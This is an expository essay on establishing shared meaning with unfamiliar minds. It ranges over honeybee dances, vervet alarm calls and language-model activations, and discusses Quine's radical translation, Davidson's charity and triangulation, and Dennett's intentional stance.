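# Establishing Shared Meaning with Minds of Unfamiliar Architecture

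## What sharing meaning with a different kind of mind involves

Establishing shared meaning with a mind of unfamiliar architecture requires working out what the signals or internal states of a very different creature or machine mean, and making oneself understood in return, without a dictionary or an interpreter. Biologists face this problem when they study animal communication, and computer scientists face it when they try to interpret artificial neural networks. Philosophers of language have long discussed it in the abstract. "Mind" here means anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether or not it has experiences.

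A honeybee that has found food dances on the comb when she returns to the hive, and the angle and duration of the dance's straight run indicate the food's direction and distance. The zoologist Karl von Frisch, who worked this out, noticed that bees under a roof, with no view of the sun, still danced in the right direction as long as they could see a patch of blue sky. When clouds crossed the patch, the dances lost their direction. He suspected that the bees were using polarised light, which human eyes barely detect. Light from any given point in the blue sky vibrates mostly in one direction, and that direction depends on the sun's position, so an animal that can see it can locate the sun from a small patch of sky.

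Von Frisch (1973) described a test of how polarised light affects the direction of bees' dances in *Decoding the Language of the Bee*. He laid a hive on its side in a dark tent and left the dancers a sideways view of a small area of sky. They pointed west, towards a feeding place 200 metres away. Then he put a round polarising foil over the comb. When the foil left the light's direction of vibration unchanged, the bees kept pointing west. When he turned the foil to the left or right, the dances turned with it, by corresponding angles.

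A person can find out what a bee's dance depends on without ever seeing it, but the resulting description of the dance may not fit the bee. This gap is clearer for distance than for direction. Chittka (2004), in *Dances as Windows into Insect Perception*, recounts an experiment in which bees flew 6 metres to food through a narrow chequered tunnel, then danced as if they had flown 195 metres. Bees that followed these dances searched in remote places where the dancers had never been. A bee judges how far she has flown by how much scenery streams across her eyes, and the close walls of a tunnel stream past very fast. "195 metres" is therefore a human conversion of an amount of image motion. However, Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025), in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, list experiments in which bees that already knew the surroundings disregarded the image motion in the tunnel.

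The bee's dance can be read as "food, 195 metres that way" or as "food that way, after this much scenery has gone past." The two readings roughly agree on ordinary flights over one kind of country, but in the tunnel only the second is true. An interpreter, meaning anyone trying to work out what another mind's signals or internal states mean, has to find the cases where such readings disagree, and may have to do so with senses that do not register the difference.

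### Signals, cues and the Umwelt

Evolutionary biologists define signals strictly. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) adopts Scott-Phillips's version, in which a signal is an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. A predator's height is only a cue when it frightens an animal off, because the animal's response evolved but the height did not evolve to cause it. Smit calls the reverse case coercion, such as a push, where the act evolved for its effect but does not depend on an evolved response.

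A cue, which merely happens to carry information, can turn into a signal, which evolved to affect a receiver. A dog has to bare its teeth before it bites, so other dogs that noticed the teeth could get away in time. Selection on both sides then turned teeth-baring into a threat that dogs now display in contests. Requiring that a signal evolved is too narrow for machines and for codes that people teach to animals, so it makes sense to also count anything designed or learned in order to affect a receiver.

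A signal and a cue can both be at work in one event. Von Frisch had one group of bees collecting from linden blossom and another from robinia. After a break in feeding, dancers coming home from the linden roused only the linden group, because the scent of the blossom clung to their bodies. The dance is a signal, but the scent looks more like a cue, since a bee picks it up simply by visiting a flower. Smit also points out that the definition of a signal doesn't refer to information. Calling something a signal makes a claim about its history but leaves open what it means.

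A creature's signals are about its Umwelt, a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (von Uexküll, 1934) describes the Umwelt as a closed unit made up of a perception world, which is everything the subject perceives, and an effect world, which is everything it does. His example was the tick, which picks out butyric acid from everything around it. He declined to ask how the acid smells to the tick and recorded only that it counts for the tick as a mark of something. An interpreter can likewise use experiments to work out which differences matter to a creature, without having to feel what the creature feels.

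The term functional reference applies to calls that seem to stand for things. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, a study of a bonobo, gives the usual test, which is whether animals reliably produce an acoustically distinct call in response to one kind of thing and whether receivers respond as if they had perceived the thing themselves. The textbook case is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and looks up when it hears the eagle call.

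The word "functional" is a hedge, and biologists disagree about how strong a hedge it is. *Aping Language*, a history of the search for language-like properties in animal calls, traces the term to the 1990s, when the evidence had gone against the idea that monkeys call in order to inform one another, though their calls might still work "as if" they did. The original test required listeners to respond correctly to the call alone. According to *Aping Language*, vervet calls no longer meet that standard, because listeners also need context. One likely reason is that the calls are less exclusive to predators than textbooks suggest. *Vervets revisited* (Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, 2015) found that the leopard, eagle and snake calls can be distinguished well by their acoustic structure, but that vervets also give similar-sounding calls in aggressive encounters. Fischer, in *Primate vocal production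 and the riddle of language evolution*, doubts that the category marks anything special, arguing that receivers would ignore any signal that wasn't tied to something fairly specific. The term is still useful for describing what receivers do, as long as it isn't taken as a finding about what the caller intends.

### Neural networks, language models, activations and embeddings

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps, or layers. Each layer is made of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The weights start out random. A training procedure then runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A large network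 has billions of weights, and its builders can inspect any one of them and still be unable to tell what it contributes. This is why the network has to be interpreted even though all its weights are visible.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further, on sample answers and on ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. While the model processes a sentence, every layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long. This list is called an activation, and it is the state of the network at one layer while it handles one input. An embedding is also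 a list of numbers, but it stands for an item such as a word, a sentence or an image. Training places the embeddings of similar items close together, so "dog" is near "puppy" and both are far from "Thursday".

Biologists have drawn comparable maps for animals. Chittka and Brockmann (2005), in *Perception Space*, describe work by Guerrieri and colleagues, who taught bees to associate one of 16 odours with sugar and then presented the other 15 to see which the bees treated as similar. A map with only three dimensions accounted for much of the bees' behaviour, and its main axis was the length of the odour molecule's carbon chain. The map could not account for cases where the bees responded as if odour A were more like B than B was like A, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. The same caution applies to embeddings, which record closeness and so leave out asymmetries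 like this one.

An activation works rather like a signal inside the network, because training shaped the early layers to produce it and the later layers to use it. To a human reader it is a cue, since training did not shape it for that purpose. The text a model writes is more like a signal to human readers, because people trained the model to write text that would serve them.

### How minds can differ

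An interpreter and a stranger can differ in their senses, as humans and honeybees do in how they perceive polarised light and the waggle dance. Von Frisch watched the dance through a pane of glass, but in a closed hive the bees follow it in the dark. *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* (Ai, Okada and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that followers detect which way the dancer is facing from the rhythm of her wagging body against their antennae. A language model that handles only text receives numbers instead of letters, because the program replaces each token with an index number before the network processes it. The word "strawberry" may arrive as one or two numbers that don't include its spelling, so the model has had to learn whatever it can do with spelling from other text. Many current models also accept images and sound, which they receive as numbers too.

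Bodies also differ, and a body determines which acts can serve as an answer. People can choose by pointing. *How to Apply the Concept of Umwelt* (Bueno-Guerra, 2018) describes substitutes that experimenters have found for animals without fingers: red-footed tortoises chose between two figures by touching a screen with their noses, and honeybees chose between two tasks by flying into one chamber or the other. A language model can only produce the next token, unless its developers connect it to other software or to a machine, so people have no glances or flinches to interpret.

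Minds also differ in their developmental history. Vervet monkeys understand alarm calls better with experience, and Smit notes that older monkeys make fewer mistakes than younger ones. A text-only language model has learned the word "hot" from sentences about stoves, weather and tempers, without ever touching a stove. Two networks of the same design that start from different random weights will generally end up with different activations for the same word, so an interpreter who has learned to read one network's activations cannot simply read the other's in the same way.

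Interpreters can be misled by the social habits they grew up with, even when their senses match those of the mind they are interpreting. Bueno-Guerra and her colleagues showed chimpanzees a "bad" experimenter, who walked into a room and hit somebody, and a "good" one, who stopped the fight and consoled the victim. Young males consistently chose the bad one. Bueno-Guerra suggests that an adolescent male may see a strong individual who hits others as a useful ally. This is only a guess, and the data were unpublished when she wrote, but it shows that the labels "good" and "bad" came from the experimenters.

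### What "shared meaning" can amount to

People who claim to have understood an animal or a machine may be claiming very different things. Four of them, from the weakest to the strongest, are:

1. Prediction: the interpreter can predict when a signal occurs.
2. Shared sorting: the receivers group the signals as the interpreter does.
3. Mutual use: each side can use the signals to get the other to do something.
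4. New content: each side can say something new, and the other understands it.

Prediction is the easiest to reach and requires only a cue. Smoke predicts fire without anyone sending a message. But almost any large set of recordings contains patterns, and some may be misleading. In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, Yovel and Rechavi (2023) warn that machine-learning algorithms tend to find spurious correlations because they use whatever information is available. For example, a program might sort calls perfectly by the background hum of each recording site.

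Shared sorting guards against that because the receivers help decide the groups, and they may well disagree with the interpreter. In a talk announcement, *From Cacophony to Communication* (2026), Yossi Yovel reports that sounds made by toddlers who cannot yet speak fall into clear groups for human listeners, but not when a program compares only their acoustics. Acoustic groupings of bat or whale calls therefore deserve suspicion until somebody has checked them with bats or whales.

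Such checks are possible. According to the Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize* (2026), Julie Elie divided zebra finch calls into 11 types and then had finches sort the calls for a food reward. The birds mixed up long-distance and short-distance contact calls, which sound very different, but never mixed up a short contact call with a short alarm call, which sound much alike. This pattern is good evidence that the birds group calls by something other than sound. It is weaker evidence of what that something is, since an interpreter could identify every group correctly and still be wrong about what the calls in it mean.

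Mutual use requires the interpreter to use the signals as well as read them. *Hacking animal communication with AI* (Jackson, 2023) mentions a robotic bee whose dance sent real bees to a specific location. This is a harder test than reading dances, because an error in the code would send the bees to the wrong place. But it shows use in only one direction. A person can watch a bee's dance and go to the location, but no bee has used a dance to send a person anywhere. The response must also depend on the signal's meaning. Clapping can make a flock of birds move, but only as a push would, without conveying a meaning.

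The Coller Dolittle grand prize, which nobody has yet won, is for an animal that communicates independently with researchers without recognising that they are human, so the researchers' signals would have to pass for those of the animal's own kind. An exchange of old, fixed calls could meet that standard. Communicating something new is harder, and Yovel and Rechavi see an obstacle in the animals' own systems, which deal with a restricted set of situations such as alarm and courtship. *The bridge of iconicity* argues that a vervet's alarm call is a direct reaction to a threat it perceives, whereas a person can name a leopard when there is none around. Bees fall somewhere in between. A dance can indicate a spot that no bee has danced before, and on a swarm the same dances indicate possible homes instead of food. Bees can therefore tell each other new things about locations, but they have no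 way to communicate about anything else.

The stages are ordered by strength, and a case need not pass through all of them. A shepherd can direct a dog by whistling without knowing how the dog categorizes the whistles. Language models nearly reverse the order. They produce and respond to sentences nobody has written before, because they learned from human text, but the activations behind those sentences are still hard to interpret at all. Whether a language model's fluent new sentences amount to shared meaning depends on what connects the words to the states that produce them.

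Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Philosophers have argued over what an interpreter could learn from behaviour and circumstances alone, and mathematicians have modelled how two parties with no common code might arrive at one. Biologists have recorded animals, played sounds back to them, taught them codes, and studied cephalopods, whose nervous systems evolved separately from ours. Researchers can also train one artificial network to put another's activations into words, or ask a network directly.

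## Interpreting an unknown speaker from behaviour alone

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist arriving among people whom no outsider has met, so no bilingual can help. Their language has no known relatives. The linguist must translate it using only what reaches the speakers' senses and what they then say and do. Quine called this task radical translation and used it to ask how much of a language anyone could recover from such evidence.

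The linguist and the speakers are both human, so they have the same kind of eyes and body, and the linguist can expect to notice the same things the speakers do. Anything that stays hidden from the linguist will probably stay hidden from an interpreter of bees or monkeys too.

### Quine's field linguist

A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". A linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Listening alone will not confirm it, because speakers do not volunteer every word that applies. If the language has words for "animal" and "rabbit", the linguist might hear the first one day and the second the next, and never learn that the second speaker would also have agreed to "animal". So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether speakers agree.

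The linguist needs to find out how these people say yes and no. Gestures are a poor guide, since a nod does not mean the same thing everywhere. Suppose speakers usually answer "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat speakers' remarks back to them and see which answer comes more often. That answer is probably yes, since people mostly agree with what they have just said. The linguist can also try each word as a reply to speakers' remarks and see which one they take more calmly. If the later work goes badly, the guess about yes and no may be wrong.

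An interpreter of bees has no equivalent of this step. A robotic bee can perform a dance for the hive, but a bee that flies off in response has acted on the dance, which is different from agreeing that it is true.

Once the linguist can recognise assent and dissent, it is possible to define what Quine called the stimulus meaning of a sentence. For a sentence S and a given speaker, it is a pair of sets:

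- S⁺ contains every stimulation s for which there is another stimulation s′ such that the speaker would dissent from S after s′ and then assent to it after s.
- S⁻ is the same, with assent and dissent exchanged.

The answer has to change because otherwise the sets would include stimulations from irrelevant surroundings. A speaker who knows that somebody is away tracking a giraffe will agree all day that he is, whatever is in front of the speaker. Quine used "stimulation" to mean a pattern of light entering the eyes over a short period, along with whatever reaches the other senses. He defined the sets in terms of stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer.

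The linguist cannot test every pattern and has to generalise from a few. This works for "Gavagai" because a rabbit stands out to everyone present. It fails for a word like "bachelor", because the occasions on which somebody agrees to "Bachelor" have no visible feature in common and depend on what that person knows about other people's marriages. With an animal, the interpreter may miss a common feature that the animal can easily see, such as the polarised light that guided von Frisch's bees.

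Speakers' knowledge can also distort the simplest cases. Quine imagined a local fly that stays near rabbits. A speaker who spots the fly may agree to "Gavagai?" when no rabbit is in view, while a linguist who has never heard of the fly would say no to "Rabbit?". The two words then differ in stimulus meaning even though they may well mean the same thing.

The linguist can also identify some logical words. If adding a word to a short sentence turns agreement into disagreement, and vice versa, the word works as "not". If speakers accept a compound exactly when they accept both of its parts, the linking word works as "and". These tests limit how illogical a people can turn out to be. A linguist who reports that they accept sentences of the form "p and not p" has mistranslated "and" or "not", because at least one of the translated words fails its test.

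Quine generalised this. He thought that when a translation makes people sound absurd, a bad translation is usually the likelier explanation. He linked this to the principle of charity, which the philosopher Neil Wilson had named. In its later, broader form, the principle requires an interpreter to assume that the other is largely consistent and largely right about the world.

Charitable translation does not remove every difference between peoples. Quine mentions islanders who are said to speak of pelicans as their half-brothers. A linguist could make this sound less odd by translating their word as "half-brother or totem associate". But the islanders would still have a short sentence that they accept for any pelican and any half-brother, while English has no short equivalent. Quine regarded this difference in grouping as a matter of fact.

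### What a word applies to and what a sentence means

So far the linguist has matched whole sentences to situations. To translate sentences that nobody has tested, or that can't be matched to situations, the linguist has to divide speech into recurring pieces and pair them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. They make a dictionary and a grammar possible, but they go beyond the evidence.

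As a whole sentence, "Gavagai" matches "Rabbit". Inside longer sentences, the word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts (such as a foot still on the rabbit), or to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life). Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes would show that "gavagai" means the whole animal only if the linguist has translated "is the same as" correctly. If the speaker's phrase instead means "belongs to the same animal as", someone using "gavagai" to talk about parts would also say yes. The linguist can therefore keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of "is the same as".

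The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* distinguishes two arguments in Quine. The argument he called "from below" concerns the inscrutability of reference, the claim that behaviour does not settle what a word applies to, and the rabbit example supports it. The argument "from above" concerns the indeterminacy of translation, the claim that incompatible translation manuals can fit all the behavioural evidence equally well. Two such manuals would disagree about whole sentences, and one might even give a sentence a true translation where the other gives it a false one, but their disagreements about other sentences would compensate. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine wrote that the indeterminacy of translation was the stronger and more serious claim.

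Quine claimed that two rival translation manuals could fit all of a speaker's behaviour equally well, and that there would then be no fact about which is right. He never produced two complete manuals, explaining that this would mean translating the whole language twice. He argued instead from how few of a language's sentences can be tested against behaviour. Noam Chomsky replied that theories in every science go beyond their evidence, and nobody concludes from this that physics has no facts. Quine answered that physicists always work within some theory, whereas people wonder what a foreigner means before they have adopted any manual. This is a difference between the two cases, but it doesn't show that the foreigner's meaning is unsettled.

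Quine also did not think that looking inside the head would help. He argued that if a bilingual's nerves linked sentences in the two languages, those links would only embody that person's private translation manual, and another bilingual could have a different one.

Gareth Evans's "Identity and Predication" (1975) answers the rabbit puzzle by looking at how words combine. Suppose speakers have a word that seems to mean "white", and they accept "white gavagai" only when a rabbit is white more or less all over. The linguist shows them a brown rabbit with one white foot. The foot is a white undetached rabbit part, so if "gavagai" applied to parts they ought to agree, but they refuse. The linguist can save the parts reading by taking "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but that meaning doesn't fit white stones, so it needs another repair. Evans thought a theory of meaning should explain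 what speakers know that lets them combine words, and the repaired reading gets the right answers only by referring to whole animals again.

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Jerry Fodor made a related argument based on the word "and". A rabbit and its parts do not satisfy the same combinations of descriptions, so a linguist who can tell when speakers are applying two descriptions to the same thing can learn what kind of thing it is. However, Quine's test for "and" covers only whole sentences. When the word joins two descriptions, a linguist determined to avoid this conclusion can still translate it as "and belongs to the same animal as something that is".

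Evans and Fodor therefore don't rule out the odd readings, but they make those readings look like bad explanations. Speakers, like linguists, have to get from a limited number of sentences to new ones, and how they do this is a fact about them. A reading that explains it is better supported than one that only fits their behaviour. This makes it hard to agree with Quine, who would have said that a preference for simple readings is only a convenience for linguists.

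The arguments don't apply to most animal calls, since the calls don't combine with anything like "white" or "and". An interpreter can match a vervet monkey's whole call with "Leopard!" without analysing it further. The call may contain nothing that applies to leopards as opposed to leopard stages.

### Working out belief and meaning together

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who built on Quine's work, shifted the question from translation to understanding. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he asked what an interpreter could know that would let them understand a stranger's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge. Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker means and believes from behaviour and circumstances alone, with no prior knowledge of the language.

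Davidson allowed the interpreter evidence of which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter may know that somebody holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses. Davidson's example was Kurt, who says "Es regnet". If Kurt and other German speakers tend to hold this sentence true when it is raining near them, that is evidence that the sentence is true when it is raining near the speaker.

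The aim is a theory of truth, in a form that Davidson adapted from the logician Alfred Tarski. It is a finite set of rules from which the conditions for the truth of every sentence follow. An invented language with very few words shows how this works:

1. "Ro" refers to the roof, and "Dun" refers to the road.
2. "Mel" applies to a thing if and only if the thing is wet.
3. A name followed by "mel" is a sentence, and is true if and only if "mel" applies to what the name refers to.
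4. "Na" in front of a sentence makes a new sentence, which is true if and only if the original is not.
5. "Ko" between two sentences makes a sentence that is true if and only if both are.

It follows that "Ro mel ko na Dun mel" is true if and only if the roof is wet and the road is not. The rules cover infinitely many sentences, including ones the interpreter has never heard. The interpreter tests the rules by checking whether speakers hold sentences true in the conditions the rules give. Nobody can separately check what "Ro" refers to, which is why Davidson agreed with Quine that reference is inscrutable.

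The difficulty is that people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Suppose a woman in a cabin says "Tolu" on ten mornings, and on each of them water is running down her window. On eight of these mornings it is raining. On the other two the sky is clear and a neighbour is hosing the roof. When the window is dry she denies "Tolu". An interpreter could read her in several ways:

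| What "Tolu" means | What she believes when she says it | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | That it is raining | 8 mornings out of 10 |
| Water is running down the window | That water is running down the window | 10 out of 10 |
| It is not raining | That it is not raining | 2 out of 10 |

Every row fits what she says, because the interpreter can offset a change in the meaning by changing the belief. If there were no limit on how wrong she could be, "Tolu" could mean anything. Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, by the interpreter's own standards, and work out the meanings from there. This assumption is called charity, although the interpreter makes it out of necessity rather than generosity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence,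 which covers how beliefs fit together, and a principle of correspondence, which covers how they fit the world.

Correspondence rules out the third reading and slightly favours the second. But suppose that on a hosing morning the woman walks outside, looks up at the clear sky and takes back "Tolu", although she can still see water on the window. On the second reading, she is wrong about something she can plainly see. The first reading explains both her mistake and her correction. One sentence would never have settled the matter, and further sentences, such as one containing a word for the hose, would test the interpretation again.

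Some indeterminacy about what a speaker means remains even after all the evidence is in, but Davidson did not think this was a disaster. In *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, he compares assigning contents to someone's thoughts with assigning numbers in measurement, where Fahrenheit and Celsius can give different numbers to the same temperature. He also recognised a limit to the comparison, since people can agree about numbers before they measure anything, but an interpreter and a stranger can't agree on how to interpret their sentences before they interpret each other.

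### Charity, humanity and creatures with other needs

An interpreter who attributes as many true beliefs as possible to a speaker can reach silly conclusions. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), Richard Grandy described Paul, who arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. This interpreter would take Paul to be saying something true about the man in the garden. Grandy thought it made more sense to attribute to Paul a mistake about the man he can see, since anyone might have made it.

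He proposed a principle of humanity instead. The interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires whose relations to each other and to the world are as similar to ours as possible. On this principle, the mornings when a hose wet the window are not evidence against the interpretation "It is raining", because water on a window would fool most people.

David Lewis, who had earlier modelled how codes arise in his signalling games, set out a longer list of constraints in a 1974 paper also called "Radical Interpretation". He imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means:

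- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his evidence and his upbringing.
- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does.
- Truthfulness: Karl takes part in a general practice of trying to speak truly and trusting others to do so.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from reasonably simple rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
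- Triangle: the beliefs we attribute to him in our language match the ones he would express in his.

Lewis preferred to apply charity and rationalisation to Karl's whole conduct before turning to his language. This order suits animals better than Davidson's, which starts from sentences held true. Lewis also separated two things that Grandy's principle combines. He assumed that Karl learns from evidence roughly as we do and has the same basic values, and that our differences come from our life histories.

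An interpreter of another species must also allow for different basic values. An interpreter who followed Grandy would have expected Bueno-Guerra's young male chimpanzees to prefer the "good" experimenter, but they chose the "bad" one. It makes more sense to start from what the creature needs to survive and reproduce than to assume shared values. The interpreter must also find out by experiment what its senses can detect. The interpreter then assumes only that the creature uses its senses well enough to meet those needs most of the time. This version of charity fits a bee or an octopus better than Davidson's or Grandy's, but a wrong guess about what the animal needs will lead to a wrong account of what its signals mean.

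The revised principle also leaves some questions open. The bee that danced after flying through the chequered tunnel was wrong if the dance is about distance, but right if it is about passing scenery. Davidson's principle of charity favours the scenery reading because it makes the bee right. The revised principle allows either reading, because a bee that judges distance by passing scenery will do well over open country, and its mistake in a tunnel is understandable.

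### Triangulation

Even if an interpreter assumes that a belief is true, she must still work out what it is about. When somebody sees a cormorant and says so, the remark has a long chain of causes, including the light reaching the speaker's eyes, the bird, and the egg from which the bird hatched. Something must make the remark about the bird rather than about another cause in the chain.

Davidson thought that it takes a second person to settle what a speaker is responding to. When two people see a cormorant, each responds to the bird and to the other's response. Their two lines of response meet at the bird, as a surveyor's bearings from two places meet at a distant point, so Davidson called this triangulation. A learner who points at the bird, asks "What's that?" and hears "A cormorant" may need several more attempts before he gets the word right, and the teacher determines whether he has.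 Davidson went further and claimed that without another person there would be no basis for calling any response right or wrong, and so no thought.

Triangulation identifies a shared object only if both parties group things alike. Davidson says that two responses count as similar only because somebody finds them similar. Two people usually group birds the same way. A person and a bee may agree about where the food is, but the bee may sort the flowers by ultraviolet markings that the person cannot see, and the person's corrections would then seem arbitrary to the bee. Triangulation across species therefore works best for things that matter to both sides and that both can detect, even if through different senses. A text-only language model has the opposite problem. It can discuss cormorants fluently with a person, but it cannot see the bird the person is pointing at.

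### Can a creature without language have beliefs?

In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that only a creature that can interpret speech has beliefs, so animals without language have none. "Rational Animals" discusses a story from Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

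Davidson asks whether the dog, if it thinks that the cat went up the oak, also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree. A person could believe the first without believing the second, because they might not know that the oak was the oldest. In the dog's case the question hardly makes sense. Davidson also doubts that the dog could think of the oak as a tree at all, since this would take many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water. No particular one of these beliefs is essential, but without plenty of them there is no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree.

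Davidson admitted that these two points show at most that there can't be much thought without language. His main argument concerns surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, rather than merely startled, he has to notice that his belief was false, so he needs the concept of a belief. Davidson thought that nobody could have beliefs without being capable of such surprise. He then argued that the concept of belief depends on the difference between what someone thinks and what is actually so, and that creatures come to grasp this difference by communicating. He conceded that he couldn't rule out other ways of grasping it.

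Donald Weiss offered a harder case than the dog. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language. One day he heats a new metal and finds that it will not bend. He tries again, paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complained that Weiss's description took too much for granted, but he agreed that if Arthur was surprised, Arthur had thoughts. Whether any animal without language can be surprised in Davidson's sense is therefore a question of evidence, and his argument gives no reason to expect that none can.

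Some experiments show how finely behaviour can separate one belief from another. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) let scrub jays store worms, which the birds preferred fresh, and peanuts, which keep. Jays that had learned that worms go bad looked for the worms after 4 hours and for the peanuts after 124. Their searches depended on what they had stored, where and how long ago. An experimenter could test Malcolm's dog in the same way, by laying the cat's scent to one tree and letting the dog see the cat vanish near another. This would show what the dog was using to pick out the tree, though not whether it believes something about "the oldest tree". It seems a mistake to require an animal's belief to match an English sentence exactly.

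Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) showed apes films in which a man watched someone hide in one of two haystacks. The hider then left while the man was away. When the man came back, the apes tended to look towards the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the hider. Perhaps they were only following a rule that people search where they last saw something. But if apes do keep track of false beliefs, it is a mistake to infer that a creature with the concept of belief must have language.

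Davidson could reply that sorting things and adjusting to events are not enough for belief, since snails do both. This reply is fair against very simple cases but less convincing against jays and apes, whose behaviour depends on combinations of information and changes when one piece of that information changes.

Davidson can also be read as making a milder claim, that animals may have beliefs but without language nobody could ever confirm it, and that talk of a dog's beliefs is only a useful way to predict the dog. This reading fits his admission that his case was incomplete, but in "Rational Animals" he says plainly that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language. The milder claim is easier to defend, but it creates another problem for him. If an animal's beliefs cannot be confirmed because its behaviour fits more than one interpretation, the same might be true of people's beliefs,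 since Davidson accepted that speech also fits more than one interpretation. He would need to show that speech narrows the possible interpretations enough to make a difference in kind.

### Dennett's alternative

Daniel Dennett offered a method that doesn't depend on speech. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, for example that an alarm clock will ring. One who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People normally take the intentional stance when they play chess against a computer, because working through its circuits or program would take far too long.

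Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense. Davidson rejected this reasoning with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might have no better explanation of its behaviour than that it wanted to destroy the plane. They would still be wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built it. Dennett could accept that a missile is a very poor case, since a simple description of its mechanism predicts its behaviour just as well. Animals are a better case because, as Davidson conceded, we often have no better way to explain what they do than by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

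The two are closer than this dispute suggests. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* notes that Davidson treats beliefs as "constructs" of our theories of interpretation and action, so he too tied belief to an interpreter. They mainly disagree about what evidence is enough.

Dennett's method also leads to experiments. In a 1983 article on animal behaviour, he took a vervet monkey, Tom, who gives a leopard call in front of another monkey, Sam, and listed explanations at different levels:

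- Level 0: Tom has a kind of leopard anxiety, and the call is a symptom of it.
- Level 1: Tom wants Sam to run into the trees.
- Level 2: Tom wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard.
- Level 3: Tom wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run into the trees.

Each level predicts different behaviour. If the call is only a symptom of anxiety, Tom should call even when he is alone. Dennett reported that lone males who meet a leopard climb a tree silently, which counts against the lowest level. He also passed on a story of a monkey who gave the leopard call with no leopard present when its group was losing a fight, and both sides ran for the trees. A single incident like this could be an accident or a trick learned by luck. Dennett advised setting up situations in which a monkey would do something surprising only if a higher level were correct.

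The most useful comparison is between a caller that wants Sam to run and one that wants him to believe something. A caller that wants to inform others has a strong reason to call when they haven't seen the leopard, but no reason when they already have. Later work mostly went against the idea that monkeys call to inform, although Dennett's levels had made clear what would count as evidence on the question.

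Even a successful test of this kind would not fully settle what the call means. Dennett noticed that it might mean "There is a leopard" or "Run into the trees". As long as every leopard is a reason to run into the trees and nothing else is, Sam will do the same thing on either reading. To tell the two readings apart, an experimenter has to find a situation in which a leopard is present but the trees are the wrong place to go.

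## Whether another mind's meanings can be put into our words

The vervet's alarm call has two readings, "There is a leopard" and "Run into the trees", and both are English sentences. An interpreter of the kind that Quine and Davidson imagined may find too many translations, but always finds at least one. Some philosophers think an interpreter could find none, because a mind might be so unlike ours that nothing we can say would match what it means.

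### Wittgenstein's lion

"If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He did not explain the remark, and readers have taken it in two main ways.

On the usual reading, we could not understand a talking lion because lions do not share our form of life, Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared activities, needs and reactions that give people's words a use. Children learn what "promise" means partly by making promises and by complaining when somebody breaks one. Elsewhere in the book, Wittgenstein wrote that we interpret an unknown language by reference to shared human behaviour. If a lion's words belonged to activities that we could never join, we would have no shared behaviour to help us interpret them.

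Wittgenstein said that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. A lion is an odd example, since lions get hungry, hunt, quarrel and look after their young. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, take the remark to be about forms of life, but they are fairly optimistic about understanding lions because lions resemble us in so many ways. They expect more trouble with the living ocean in Stanislaw Lem's novel *Solaris*, which shows no clear sign of having goals like ours or of keeping track of anything around it.

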